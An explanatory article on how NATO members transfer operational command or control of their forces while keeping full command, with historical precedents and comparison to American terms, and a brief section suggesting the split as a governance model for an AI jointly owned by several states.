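# NATO transfer of authority and the split between full command and operational control, with its use as a model for a jointly built AI

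## Why do NATO members divide command over their forces?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is an alliance of European and North American states, whose members have promised since 1949 to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. It has its own headquarters, staffs and commanders but, according to *Reform of NATO's Integrated Military Command Structure* (1999), very few permanent forces. It fights and trains with soldiers, ships and aircraft that its members lend it conditionally. Each government keeps what NATO calls *full command*, its complete power over its own forces in operations, administration and discipline. It gives a NATO commander a narrower authority, either *operational command* or *operational control*, through what is called a *transfer of authority*.

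Troops from several countries who fight in one place need one person to direct them. But each government answers at home for what happens to its own troops, so it wants the final say over them. Any compromise between these needs has drawbacks, and *Multinational Land Formations and NATO* (Young, 1997) gives an example. In May 1994 the Dutch general M. J. Wilmink, who commanded NATO's land forces in central Europe, told the region's army chiefs about a recent exercise. When the battle changed, he had ordered one national force to hand over some of its units to another. The officer who received the order first had to get approval from his own national authorities, and Wilmink nearly lost the battle because of the delay.

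Young (2000) writes in *Multinational Land Forces and the NATO Force Structure Review* that armies fear a foreign general will break up their formations or handle them badly, and that the problem is worse on land than at sea or in the air. The design of a ship or an aircraft largely determines what it can do, so a commander who borrows one has few ways to rearrange it. A land force is a team of different arms that a commander assembles for a particular job and may have to reorganize partway through. The land commander therefore needs more authority than an admiral does, including the powers that governments least like to give away.

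Law only partly explains why members divide command. In 1994 a working group from eight armies, including the American, British, French and German, studied what authority a multinational commander requires. It found no legal or constitutional bar in any of the region's countries to granting operational command, the broader of the two authorities that NATO commanders receive, but added that political sensitivities might rule it out. Young does count national laws and financial regulations among the obstacles to treating an allied commander like a national one, and he finds them most troublesome in logistics. But the region's governments could lawfully have given allied commanders more authority to direct troops in the field than they were willing to grant.

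The treaty also lets each member choose how to help an ally under attack. Article 5, the mutual-defence clause, obliges each member to help by taking "such action as it deems necessary". NATO's senior manual, *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), which the member states approve, includes this wording. Since members have kept the right to decide what they will do in a war, they have little reason to give that right to a general beforehand.

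### Who decides and who commands

NATO's highest political body is the North Atlantic Council (NAC), where all members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. In a crisis, the Council issues an initiating directive that sets the operation's political objectives and the result the Alliance wants. The Military Committee, made up of the members' chiefs of defence, advises the Council and passes guidance down to two strategic commanders. One develops NATO's future capabilities, and the other, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), is in charge of all NATO operations. By tradition, SACEUR is an American officer who also holds a US command.

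SACEUR works from Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), near Mons in Belgium. NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)* (2024) lists three joint force commands below SHAPE, at Brunssum in the Netherlands, Naples in Italy and Norfolk in the United States. Each must be able to run a major operation that combines land, sea and air forces. The land command is at Izmir, the maritime command at Northwood and the air command at Ramstein. These headquarters belong to the NATO Command Structure, which stays in place even when it has no forces to command.

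The troops come from NATO's "force structure", the national and multinational units, with their own headquarters, that members place at its disposal permanently or temporarily. NATO acknowledges that the rules for deploying these units and transferring authority over them can vary from country to country. A commander who receives a Danish battalion and a Spanish one may therefore hold different powers over each.

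SACEUR draws up the command arrangements for an operation and names the officers who will hold authority at each level. The Military Committee must then endorse the arrangements, and the Council must approve them. A member state therefore has a say over the whole operation, including what other countries' forces do, through its seat on the Council. It also has sole say over its own contingent because the troops belong to it.

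### What "command" means in an alliance

NATO defines *command* as the authority of a member of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Directing means setting the objectives, actions and resources, and coordinating means bringing the assigned forces into harmony. *Control* is the narrower authority that a commander exercises "over part of the activities" of subordinate organisations, or of organisations not normally under their command, and it includes responsibility for carrying out orders. An officer may therefore control a unit for one purpose while somebody else commands it.

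NATO also warns, in a note to its definitions, that "command" implies less authority in international use than within one country. A British officer in command of British troops belongs to a chain that also pays, promotes and disciplines them. A NATO general who commands the same troops has no such chain behind him, because full command exists only within national services and nations delegate something less. Even SACEUR traditionally receives only operational command in an operation, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2024), a NATO training body.

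NATO divides command but keeps *unity of command*, the old military principle that all forces should operate under one designated commander. That commander must have "the requisite authority" to direct all the forces towards the agreed objective, which can be well short of complete authority. At a minimum, the commander would normally hold operational control over all NATO forces in the area of the operation. NATO accepts in the same passage of its doctrine that nations will place constraints on the use of their contributions. If officers cannot settle a difference, they may refer it up the chain to the strategic level.

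Where even this much is not possible, the fallback is *unity of effort*, in which separate commanders pursue a common aim under clear arrangements for coordination. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) covers both ideas under the heading "Unity of command or unity of effort".

NATO's senior manual also ranks the ways organisations can work alongside each other, from coexistence, where they only know of one another, up to coalition. In cooperation, the step just below coalition, each partner keeps all its authority and autonomy. In a coalition, the partners hand over "a defined level" of both to a single authority. Most of the argument about NATO command is about where to set that level.

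### Foch's appointment in 1918

The Allies of the First World War reached a similar compromise in less than three weeks, during a German offensive. The reference entry *Abbeville Conference* gives the steps. On 26 March 1918, at Doullens, the British and French governments gave the French general Ferdinand Foch the task of coordinating their armies on the Western Front. A week later, at Beauvais, they gave him strategic direction of operations. On 14 April he became commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France.

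In the Beauvais agreement, printed in *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander* (1918), the British, French and American governments gave Foch all the powers he needed to coordinate their armies effectively. Their commanders-in-chief kept the tactical direction of their own troops, and each could appeal to his government if, in his own opinion, an order from Foch endangered his army. The appeal clause, which WWI Today gives in full, left open whether he had to obey the order while his government decided.

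David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, explained the thinking a few days later in a statement printed as *Lloyd George on Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander* (1918). He said that a supreme commander has strategic, tactical and administrative functions. The administrative function meant control of the organisation itself, with the power to appoint and dismiss officers and generals. He called that power "difficult or almost impossible" to give to a foreigner when the army was a national one. He added that any arrangement would be "futile and mischievous" without goodwill and a public ready to support the authorities in the strategy that the governments had chosen.

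When the Allied leaders discussed extending the supreme command to Italy, Lloyd George reminded them of the right of appeal and called it "a very important reservation", according to the US State Department's record of the meeting. The Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, then agreed that Italian troops fighting in France would come under the Beauvais terms. For the front in Italy, he accepted only the weaker Doullens formula, under which Foch coordinated but did not direct. Foch's authority over Italian soldiers therefore depended on where they were fighting.

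NATO's founders divided command in much the same way as the Beauvais agreement, whether or not they had it in mind. The foreign commander directs operations, and the home government keeps control of the army as an institution.

### SACEUR and the 1954 resolution

Foch's powers were an emergency measure. In 1950 the NATO allies wanted an arrangement that would also work in peacetime, and they agreed on a supreme commander with what NATO's history of its command structure calls "sufficient delegated authority" to organise and train national units into one force before any war began. In December the Council settled on an integrated structure, and the allies chose Dwight Eisenhower, who had led the Allied forces in Western Europe in the Second World War, as the first SACEUR. SHAPE opened at Rocquencourt in France on 2 April 1951. The rest of the structure took longer to settle, and command in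 the Northern Region, which covered Norway, Denmark and the waters around them, required years of what NATO describes as delicate negotiations.

In December 1950 the Western powers agreed that West Germany should contribute to the common defence. This led to a 1952 treaty for a European Defence Community, which would have merged the members' troops into a common European army. The French Assembly rejected the treaty at the end of August 1954, as the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, reminded parliament that October (Hansard, 1954). The vote had more than one cause, but it shows that the allies considered a full merger of forces as an alternative to divided command, and that a leading member rejected it.

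Nine states met in London from 28 September to 3 October 1954 to find a replacement. They were the United States, Canada, West Germany, Italy and the five signatories of the Brussels Treaty, an earlier defence pact, according to CVCE's *Final Act of the Nine-Power Conference* (1954). The North Atlantic Council, not the conference, gave SACEUR new powers. It did so in Paris on 22 October, in NATO's *Resolution adopted by the North Atlantic Council to implement Section IV* (1954) of the London Final Act.

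The resolution placed all members' forces stationed in SACEUR's area under his authority or that of another NATO command. It exempted forces meant for overseas territories and others that NATO recognised as suitable to stay under national command. Members had to report which forces they intended to hold back and give broad reasons. SACEUR directly controlled the higher training of the forces assigned to him, and he could call for reports and carry out inspections. He decided where forces should be placed, but only after "consultation and agreement" with the national authorities. He could also direct the use of whatever logistical resources the members had made available to him.

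Under the resolution, governments could not move combat forces under SACEUR within his area, or send them into action there, without his consent, subject to political guidance from the Council. The resolution also required SACEUR to name a senior officer to report on force levels to the Western European Union, the body through which seven of the London powers had agreed limits on their forces on the continent. With German rearmament about to begin, these provisions suggest that the allies wanted integrated command to keep watch on one another as well as to have a commander for a war with the Soviet Union.

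The Council finally instructed the Military Committee to change its directives to match. Young cites a later paper in that line, MC 57/3, *Overall Organization of the Integrated NATO Forces*, as a source for the definitions of operational command, operational control and the levels below them. It dates from July 1981 and was classified NATO Confidential, so for years outsiders knew the rules mainly through glossaries and manuals that repeated them. MC 57/3 may no longer be the governing text, though the definitions have changed little. The 2022 doctrine omits it from its references and lists two others, MC 53/3 on SACEUR's terms of reference and MC 324/3 on the command structure.

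### Why planners of a joint AI take an interest

The same arrangement could be used for an advanced AI system that several states build and own together. Someone would have to assign the system's daily work, because the partner governments could hardly meet over every task. But if the system came to matter to a partner's security as much as an army does, that partner would hesitate to leave the final say to the others. NATO separates the power to assign tasks to forces from the final say over those forces, and it has more than seventy years of experience with this division.

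The comparison needs a few terms from AI. A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called its *model weights*. Developers set these numbers through *training*, in which the model works through large amounts of text or practice tasks while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The weights are stored as computer files, which people can copy. To use the model, an operator loads the weights onto suitable machines. Each working instance is a *running copy*, and one set of weights can supply thousands of them at once, all on different jobs. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further without asking its developers. The *alignment target* is the set of values, rules and priorities that the developers train the model to follow, such as which requests it should refuse or whose instructions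 come first when two users disagree. Giving a running copy a job ordinarily changes neither the weights nor the target, but whoever retrains the model changes its weights and can choose a new target.

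## What may a commander do at each level of command?

NATO's senior manual defines seven kinds of authority over a force. Five of them, from widest to narrowest, are full command, operational command (OPCOM), operational control (OPCON), tactical command (TACOM) and tactical control (TACON). The other two, administrative control and logistics control, concern matters such as personnel and supply. Once NATO receives OPCOM or OPCON over a force, NATO commanders can pass narrower authorities down their own chain of command.

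In its doctrine for the conduct of operations, NATO distinguishes the levels by five activities: organising the force for a particular job, assigning missions, delegating authority, coordinating movement and protection, and planning. The table adds discipline and supply, which mostly stay with governments. NATO's definitions do not settle every entry; they do not mention planning, for instance, so that column is inferred from what a commander may direct at each level.

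| Level | Reorganise the force | Assign missions | Delegate authority | Coordinate movement and protection | Plan | Discipline | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full command | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Operational command (OPCOM) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Operational control (OPCON) | No, unless agreed | Within set limits | Up to OPCON | Yes | Within set limits | No | No |
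| Tactical command (TACOM) | No | Tasks only | TACON only | Yes | For the task | No | No |
| Tactical control (TACON) | No | No | Not mentioned | Locally | Local moves and defence | No | No |
| Administrative control (kept by nations) | No | No | Not mentioned | No | Administration only | Personnel matters | Yes |
| Logistics control | No | Logistics work only | Not mentioned | Logistics units only | Logistics only | No | Priorities, but not national stocks |

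An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a country lends NATO a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, made up of three battalions. Its mission is to defend a river crossing. A NATO general wants to give it five orders:

- send one battalion to join a neighbouring formation;
- stop defending the river and attack across it;
- move to another region;
- take a particular road;
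- punish a soldier who fell asleep on guard.

### Full command

Only the brigade's superiors in its own country's forces may give all five orders, because full command never passes to NATO.

Countries also use the lower levels among their own officers, so a general can hold much less than full command over troops from his own country. In the British edition of the manual, the Chief of the Defence Staff delegates OPCOM over British forces to a joint commander, normally the Chief of Joint Operations. That officer may then give OPCON, TACOM or TACON to a British commander in the field.

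### Operational command

A commander with OPCOM may assign missions or tasks to subordinate commanders, deploy units, reassign forces, and keep or delegate lower levels of authority. The general may therefore detach the battalion, order the attack, move the brigade to another region and choose its road. He may not give his fifth order, to punish the soldier, because OPCOM does not include responsibility for administration, and the sending country keeps authority over discipline.

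Detaching the battalion is the order that most clearly requires OPCOM. Under the 2019 edition of NATO's *AJP-3*, since replaced, only commanders with full command or OPCOM may "task organize" a unit, which means regrouping its parts and giving them separate missions. General Wilmink tried to use a power of this kind in his 1994 exercise when he ordered one national force to hand over units to another.

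The 2019 edition also allowed a commander with OPCOM to employ a force "for any purpose". Governments can still attach conditions to a transfer, and the 2025 doctrine refers to use within the commander's assigned area of operations. The general could move the brigade to another region of that area, but OPCOM alone would not let him send it to another continent.

NATO has changed its wording on what a commander with OPCOM may delegate. *AJP-3(B)* (2011) and the 2019 edition let the commander delegate "operational and/or tactical control". The 2022 definition changes this to "operational and/or tactical command and/or tactical control". Read literally, the new wording omits OPCON and lets the commander delegate OPCOM itself. NATO almost certainly did not mean to omit OPCON, since the same chapter describes commanders delegating it. It is less clear whether NATO meant to let commanders delegate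 OPCOM, though the 2025 doctrine says that a delegation may be total or partial.

### Operational control

Operational control (OPCON) is the authority to direct forces to accomplish specific missions or tasks, usually within limits of function, time or location. A commander with OPCON may also deploy the units and keep or assign tactical command or control of them, but may not employ a unit's components separately. OPCON does not include administrative or logistic control.

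In its 2025 doctrine, NATO calls the difference between OPCOM and OPCON "very distinct". With OPCOM, a commander, usually SACEUR, can use the forces throughout his assigned area of operations. With OPCON, he can use them only within the strategic plan that the North Atlantic Council has approved, and he must keep the force's structure intact unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

The general with OPCON therefore cannot detach the battalion. One practical reason NATO gives for this rule is sustainment. The three battalions may share a single repair company or field hospital, and a battalion that leaves the brigade loses that support. Another is that some contributions combine parts from different countries that depend on one another to function. The rule also suits governments that fear a foreign general will break up their formations, although the 2025 text does not mention this.

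Whether SACEUR may move the brigade to another region depends on the plan. Suppose the Council has approved a plan for the north of his area and a second crisis begins in the south. SACEUR could send the brigade south if he held OPCOM over it. If he held only OPCON, he could use it only under the northern plan, unless he received wider authority or a new plan covered the south. The limits can be tighter. The 2019 edition describes forces that a commander may use only for a single phase of an operation, and adds that a country may want such a limit for its own reasons.

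The manuals differ on whether a commander with OPCON may change a force's mission. The 2019 edition lets him give the force a mission that is distinct from his own overall mission but related to it. An attack across the river would qualify if it helped to defend the region and the plan allowed it. In the U.S. Army's *FM 3-16*, a 2024 manual on multinational operations, a table of the powers at each NATO level reserves the assignment of missions to full command and OPCOM. The NATO text is the better guide because it explains the rule in more detail and fits NATO's own definition of OPCON, which refers to directing forces towards "specific missions or tasks". But an officer trained on the American table might refuse an order that his NATO superior thought routine.

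The two remaining orders are simpler. With OPCON the general may choose the brigade's road, and he still may not punish the soldier.

### What happens as authority passes down

A commander cannot delegate more authority than he has received. If the country gave NATO only OPCON over the brigade, neither SACEUR nor any commander below him may split it up. A government can therefore protect the structure of its force at every level below SACEUR by limiting the authority it grants him.

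Even if SACEUR holds OPCOM, the officer who runs the operation may not. According to the 2011 doctrine, SACEUR normally delegates OPCON to a joint force commander once the force is assembled, and that commander can delegate it further. In a fictitious example from Prescott's *Understanding Supported/Supporting Interrelationships* (2022), SACEUR wants to keep the sea lanes open and gives the commander of a southern task force OPCON over the forces needed for that commander's share of the job. If our brigade were among them, the task force commander could direct it as a whole but would have to ask SACEUR before breaking it up.

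The officer who delegates authority may also change its conditions. SACEUR could add a time limit to the southern commander's OPCON or loosen a limit he had set himself, but not one that the lending government had set.

### Tactical command and tactical control

A *mission* here is an objective together with its purpose, such as holding the river so that reinforcements can arrive. A *task* is one job within a mission, such as guarding a bridge. A commander with TACOM may assign tasks to a force, but only to accomplish the mission that a higher authority has set. He may also keep or delegate tactical control.

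Suppose the joint force commander lends the brigade to a division under TACOM to guard a bridge for three days. The division commander may place the brigade at the bridge and tell it which road to take. He may not order it to attack on the far bank, because that would change the mission. He also may not detach the battalion or send the brigade to another region. In the 2019 edition, NATO recommends TACOM when the superior commander accepts that someone needs more troops for a task but wants them back intact for a later role. Commanders usually apply it to units with unique capabilities, and the arrangement ends when the task is complete or the time is up.

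TACON is the detailed and usually local direction of movements or manoeuvres needed for a job that somebody else has assigned. NATO generally uses it for a unit located inside another unit's boundaries. If the brigade had to camp overnight in a neighbouring division's area, the division might receive TACON over it. The division's commander could then tell the brigade where to camp, which part of the perimeter to defend and which road to take through the area, but he could give none of the other four orders.

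The order to take a particular road is the only one of the five that a commander may give at every level from full command to TACON. In the U.S. Army's table, commanders at all five levels may likewise set measures that control manoeuvre. Two large formations that try to use the same road at the same time will block it, so somebody there has to decide which goes first. A government loses little by letting a foreign officer decide.

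NATO's *coordinating authority* is weaker than any of these. Its holder can require the organisations involved to consult one another but cannot compel them to agree. He could summon the brigade's staff to a meeting about the road. If they rejected his proposal and further discussion failed, he would have to refer the matter to the appropriate authority.

### Administration, discipline and supply

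Administrative control covers personnel management, supply, services and other matters outside a force's operational missions. NATO notes that no NATO or coalition commander has it over assigned forces, but a few paragraphs later the manual allows authority over "a defined matter" to be delegated as administrative control. The two statements are compatible if the second concerns arrangements within one country's forces, though NATO does not say this explicitly. A British addition to the manual describes such a case, in which a unit comes under another headquarters for certain administrative matters only.

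The general can therefore report the sleeping soldier to the soldier's own superiors, but he cannot punish the soldier himself under any level of command that NATO receives. He would naturally approach the national contingent commander, the senior officer a country appoints to look after its troops in a multinational force. NATO's 2011 doctrine makes this officer responsible for the administrative and logistic support of his country's forces. This officer may also hold a key post in the NATO chain of command, and then he serves two superiors.

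Supply is less strictly national than discipline. Logistics control lets a NATO commander synchronise, prioritise and integrate the work of the logistics units assigned to him, including *national support elements*, the units that a country sends to supply and maintain its own contingent. He could send the brigade's fuel convoys out of the port before another country's ammunition, or have two countries' lorries share a route. He could not give the brigade's fuel to somebody else, because logistics control gives no authority over stocks that a nation owns unless the transfer document or NATO's logistics policy provides for it.

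Governments can decide whether to grant logistics control, and the letter that records the transfer of authority specifies how much they grant. NATO has not settled the terminology. The 2011 doctrine defined logistics control, but the 2019 edition replaced the term with "some level of authority over logistics". The 2022 manual restored the term with nearly the same definition as in 2011. According to a footnote in the manual, NATO's terminology office had the definition for modification.

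NATO's 2011 and 2019 texts exclude responsibility for administration and logistics from OPCOM, while the 2022 note excludes only administration. The change probably makes little practical difference, because NATO commanders do not receive administrative control, under which NATO lists supply, and they need a separate grant for logistics control. A general with OPCOM could order the brigade to attack but still could not order its country to send more fuel.

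### How American terms differ

US forces use several of the same words for different powers. *JP 3-16*, the US joint manual on multinational operations, equates NATO's full command with what Americans call *national command*. The President cannot give up this command and may end American participation in a multinational operation at any time.

*Combatant command* (COCOM), which comes first in the US list of command relationships, differs from full command, though the two are easy to confuse. The U.S. Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) describes COCOM as an authority that federal law gives to the heads of the highest American operational commands. It includes direction over logistics, and they cannot delegate it. Because COCOM belongs to a general or admiral below the President, it is one part of national command. Below COCOM, the list includes only OPCON, TACON and a relationship called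 *support*, not OPCOM or TACOM.

American OPCON includes some of what NATO puts under OPCOM. It is the authority to organise and employ commands and forces, assign tasks, designate objectives and give the direction necessary to accomplish the mission. The definition contains no limits of function, time or location, and no ban on employing a unit's components separately. It excludes logistics, administration, discipline, unit training and "internal organization". The last exclusion leaves some doubt about how far a commander may rearrange a unit, but sending a whole battalion to join another formation looks more like organising forces than changing the battalion internally.

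Suppose an American general receives the brigade with a document that says only "OPCON". If he follows his national training, he might detach the battalion and expect no objection. But if the document uses NATO's definition, he would have exceeded his authority. The opposite mistake could occur in a coalition led by the United States. A European government might grant OPCON believing that its brigade would stay together, then learn that the American headquarters had assigned one of the battalions elsewhere.

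TACON can also mislead. The American and NATO definitions are worded similarly, both referring to the detailed direction of movements or manoeuvres, but US forces use TACON for much larger purposes. A US joint force commander generally gives his air commander TACON over the aircraft that the other services make available. According to the U.S. Air Force, TACON is enough to direct the application of force within an assigned mission. An American with TACON over the brigade might therefore expect to choose what its artillery fires at, whereas a NATO officer might expect to assign the brigade a road and a place to camp. American TACON seems to include some of the authority that NATO calls TACOM.

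The American definition of *administrative control* explicitly includes discipline. The senior Air Force commander in an operation normally holds this authority over his assigned Air Force personnel, usually alongside OPCON, so he can direct them and see to their discipline. He has no disciplinary power over a foreign soldier under his OPCON, by either country's definition.

The Air Force classes *support* as a command relationship, for use when neither OPCON nor TACON is appropriate. In NATO, a higher officer can name one commander as "supported" and another as "supporting". Prescott, a US Army officer who wrote his article at the Joint Warfare Centre, says this is "not a command relationship", because the two commanders are equals with no authority over each other. Even so, NATO gives the supported commander "general direction of the supporting effort". If the two commanders disagree, they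 take the dispute to the officer who set up the arrangement.

As a member of NATO, the United States has agreed to the Alliance's definitions, so in a NATO operation its officers should use OPCON in the NATO sense. Elsewhere the parties have to check what the term means. The US-South Korean Combined Forces Command defines its own command relationships in its directives, according to the U.S. Army. *JP 3-16* warns that partners might not share the American vocabulary, and says that nations negotiate a multinational commander's authority and specify it in the agreements that set up the force. A government that lends a brigade outside NATO would be safer stating in such an agreement whether the commander may separate the battalions than relying on the word "OPCON".

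## How does authority pass to NATO, and how is it taken back?

A government decides how much authority to grant NATO, but NATO holds none of it until the transfer takes effect. Before then, according to NATO's 2011 doctrine, its commanders can only plan.

Suppose NATO is considering a peacekeeping operation in a country outside the Alliance, and one member might contribute a brigade like the one in the river example. The 2011 doctrine describes the steps in detail, and NATO has kept the main ones in its current manuals.

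### From the first decision to the transfer

NATO's planners begin with a *concept of operations*, an outline of what the commander intends to achieve and with what resources. The Council then issues a *force activation directive*, which instructs SACEUR to start assembling a force. NATO prefers to issue the directive when it approves the concept, so that governments can look for troops while the staff writes the detailed plan. Any member can stop the operation at this stage by withholding its consent in the Council.

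Next, SACEUR tells governments what he needs, though he may already have consulted them informally. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), they need to know which forces and special capabilities he wants, where they must go, when they must be available and in what order they should arrive. They also need to know which command authority they would have to transfer, so a government can learn whether NATO wants OPCOM or OPCON over its brigade before it commits itself. NATO describes SACEUR as requesting forces from its members, and he cannot requisition them.

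Governments reply with informal offers, and SACEUR calls a *force generation conference* of possible contributors and NATO headquarters. He assembles a proposed force from the offers, and the participants discuss how to move it. Our government can offer the whole brigade, one battalion or nothing, without any other member's agreement. If enough governments hold back, the operation will be short of troops even though all of them supported it in the Council. Under NATO's 2025 doctrine, SACEUR keeps seeking contributions during the operation as long as his list of requirements has gaps.

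Countries outside NATO can take part if the Council agrees. Since they have not signed NATO's agreements, each must sign letters covering its participation, finance and security. NATO or one of its members also assesses their forces, unless those forces already hold a NATO certificate. The assessors check, among other things, whether the troops can communicate with other contingents in English and what political limits their government has placed on them.

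The Council can issue an *execution directive* to begin the operation once it has approved the operation plan and the list of forces is ready. Every member has to agree again, so a government that was willing to prepare for the operation may still refuse to start it. SACEUR then sends the participating countries an *activation order*, which starts the release of national forces and the transfer of authority. The order also releases money from the Alliance's common funds and allows NATO's own headquarters to deploy.

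The brigade's government must still authorise the transfer. Even after the Alliance has approved an operation, a country may need further approval at home before it can send reinforcements, so NATO's planners have to allow for the likely delay in the deployment timetable.

NATO's manuals are inconsistent about when the transfer should take place. The 2011 doctrine puts it at the force's arrival in the area of operations. One passage of the 2025 doctrine repeats this, but another calls for transfer as early as is feasible, either in a NATO assembly area or where the force embarks. Transfer at embarkation gives the NATO commander authority over the brigade during the voyage. Until the transfer happens, the government can turn the ship around without having to take anything back from NATO. NATO's reason for early transfer is that it helps to coordinate the deployment, including the journey.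 In 2011 it gave the same reason for transfer on arrival, which makes less sense because most of the journey is over by then.

The sequence can also change when time is short. The Council may let a headquarters and *enabling forces*, the units that prepare the way for the rest, deploy before it approves the operation plan. SACEUR then issues a separate order that starts the transfer of those units. A government can still send troops ahead without the Council's permission, but they remain under national authority. For its former Response Force, which had to move at very short notice, NATO required the transfer before deployment began.

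### Conditions on the transfer

In its 2025 doctrine, NATO calls the process a "conditional transfer of national authorities". Each government sets its own conditions, such as what NATO may use the force for, when and where. Our government might grant OPCON for patrols in the northern province until the end of June. An operations centre at SHAPE makes sure the receiving commander gets the specified degree of authority. The commander needs to know about any restrictions before he plans.

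Some matters stay wholly or partly with the government whatever the conditions. Besides discipline and administration, NATO lists maintenance, supply, movement to and within the theatre, and some medical care as areas where its influence may be restricted. A general who can order a patrol may therefore be unable to decide where the brigade sends its wounded.

NATO distinguishes *transfer*, which moves authority from one chain of command to another, from *delegation*, which passes it from a commander to a subordinate within one chain. The government transfers authority when it gives SACEUR OPCON over the brigade, and SACEUR delegates that authority when he passes OPCON to the officer running the operation. The transfer limits every later delegation, since no commander can pass on more authority than he received.

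A commander who delegates authority remains responsible for the result. He decides how his subordinate should use the authority, and he may intervene to "regain" it during the mission. Confusingly, NATO also uses "retain" for taking authority back after the subordinate has finished the mission. A government that transfers authority has no comparable position in NATO's chain of command, so it cannot instruct the officer running the operation as SACEUR can. It influences him through the conditions it has set, through the Council and, ultimately, through its power to withdraw the brigade.

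NATO has not used these words consistently. Its senior manual and its 2011 doctrine both describe nations as delegating authority to NATO commanders. In the 2011 doctrine, nations "delegate only operational command or operational control". If this were delegation in the 2025 sense, the government would be another superior in SACEUR's chain, entitled to direct his day-to-day use of the brigade. The 2025 wording better describes how the two chains work side by side.

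### Authority that NATO holds in peacetime

NATO can respond to an unidentified aircraft approaching its airspace without going through the whole activation sequence each time. Since 1961 its members have kept fighters ready to take off at short notice under an arrangement called *air policing*, which NATO turned into a broader air defence mission during 2026. SACEUR has overall responsibility. According to NATO, three air operations centres, in Spain, Germany and Norway, monitor up to 30,000 air movements a day over European NATO territory. When an aircraft needs intercepting, the relevant centre decides which base will send fighters. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter aircraft of their own, so other members send jets and crews to their bases for four months at a time.

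Authority to launch a fighter did not necessarily include authority to open fire. Euronews (2025) reported that one country might let its pilots shoot at an object based on radar readings, while another might require them to see it first. Countries could also have different rules about the weapons their jets carried. According to Defense One (2025), the decision to engage might rest with the pilot or go all the way up to SACEUR.

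In September 2025 nearly 20 drones violated Polish airspace. NATO officials said national restrictions had caused no problem on that occasion, but two days after the incursion NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen the defence of its eastern members. According to the Spanish Defence Staff, the operation introduced a collective policy for air defence in a region where each state had previously been responsible for its own.

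At their Ankara summit in July 2026, the allies agreed to turn Baltic air policing into an air defence mission. According to Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, this moved the authority to open fire from national capitals to SACEUR, who delegates it to the pilot through the operations centre in Germany. Contributing countries may still restrict what their own jets do. According to Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026), Lithuania's Defence Ministry confirmed that the mission changed in August. In September, Italian jets on the new mission shot down a drone over Lithuania that had probably come from Russia.

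It is less certain how much the law changed. In its October 2026 account of the new mission, NATO makes SACEUR responsible for how it is conducted but does not mention any transfer of firing authority from national governments. Practice had also begun to change before the summit. After a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia on 8 June, the Latvian defence minister said that NATO command had made the decision, Großwald reported.

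On land, NATO can have troops in place for years before it commands them. Its members had kept multinational battle groups in Eastern Europe since 2017. Within a week of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, SACEUR asked the contributing governments to give him command of the battle groups. The Netherlands and its partners agreed, according to *SACEUR To Assume Command Of eFP Battle Groups* (2022), and the Dutch defence minister informed parliament. The transfer could be quick because the troops were already deployed, but it still needed the governments' approval.

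NATO has since made more of these arrangements in advance. *Rebalancing NATO's Command* (Ruiz Palmer and Simón, 2026) describes the regional defence plans that the allies approved in 2023 and a new "force model" for supplying troops to carry them out. The model reportedly calls for 100 brigades, 1,400 fighter aircraft and 250 warships and attack submarines at high readiness. NATO also replaced the Response Force with an Allied Reaction Force in 2024. Under the force model, members assign particular forces beforehand to the defence of particular allies. SACEUR can therefore know which brigade he expects to use, and where, before he has authority to send it.

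The 2025 doctrine also allows governments to transfer authority under "a specific arrangement" instead of waiting for an execution directive. The Eurocorps, a headquarters that several European countries run under their own treaty, has an agreement with NATO on its possible use under SACEUR's operational command. Agreeing in advance is older than the new plans. In 2011, NATO already allowed the conditions in a standing defence plan to start the activation of forces without a new Council directive.

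NATO's 2025 doctrine leaves forces under national control until their governments transfer authority over them, except for forces already covered by standing arrangements, so SACEUR does not command all 100 brigades in peacetime. The defence plans are secret and may contain more precise agreements on when governments will transfer forces. In the published doctrine, the main change for land forces is that governments make more of their choices before a crisis.

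### Who must consent at home

Each NATO country decides who must approve a deployment. In Germany, the parliament, the Bundestag, must approve any armed deployment, in principle beforehand. The Federal Constitutional Court established this in July 1994, in a case about German participation in operations in the Adriatic, over Bosnia and in Somalia. The court also held that the constitution allows Germany to join military operations of a collective security system, including NATO's. In 2008 it applied the approval rule to German crews on NATO radar aircraft over Turkey.

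Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 sets out the procedure for approving deployments. The government's request must state the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, capabilities, planned duration and expected cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. Planning and preparation do not count as deployment, so German officers can attend the force generation conference without a vote. In an emergency the government may send troops first, but it must then seek approval without delay and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag may also revoke its consent.

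If our brigade were German, the Bundestag's mandate would limit what Germany could transfer. Suppose the mandate allowed 3,000 soldiers in the northern province for a year. If the Council changed the operation plan to require 4,000 soldiers or a move south, the German government would need a new mandate from the Bundestag before SACEUR could have the extra soldiers or move the brigade.

The best-known American rule on who commands U.S. forces is Presidential Decision Directive 25, which President Bill Clinton issued in May 1994, some months after 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. It dealt mainly with United Nations peace operations. According to the public summary, the President "retains and will never relinquish command authority over U.S. forces", but may place them under the operational control of a foreign commander case by case.

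The directive defined that control narrowly. A foreign UN commander could give tasks to American units that the President had already deployed, but could not change their mission, send them outside the area the President had agreed to, separate units, divide their supplies, discipline or promote anyone, or alter their internal organisation. These limits are closer to NATO's OPCON than to the ordinary American version, which on paper gave a foreign brigade under an American general less protection against being split up than the directive gave an American brigade under a foreign UN general.

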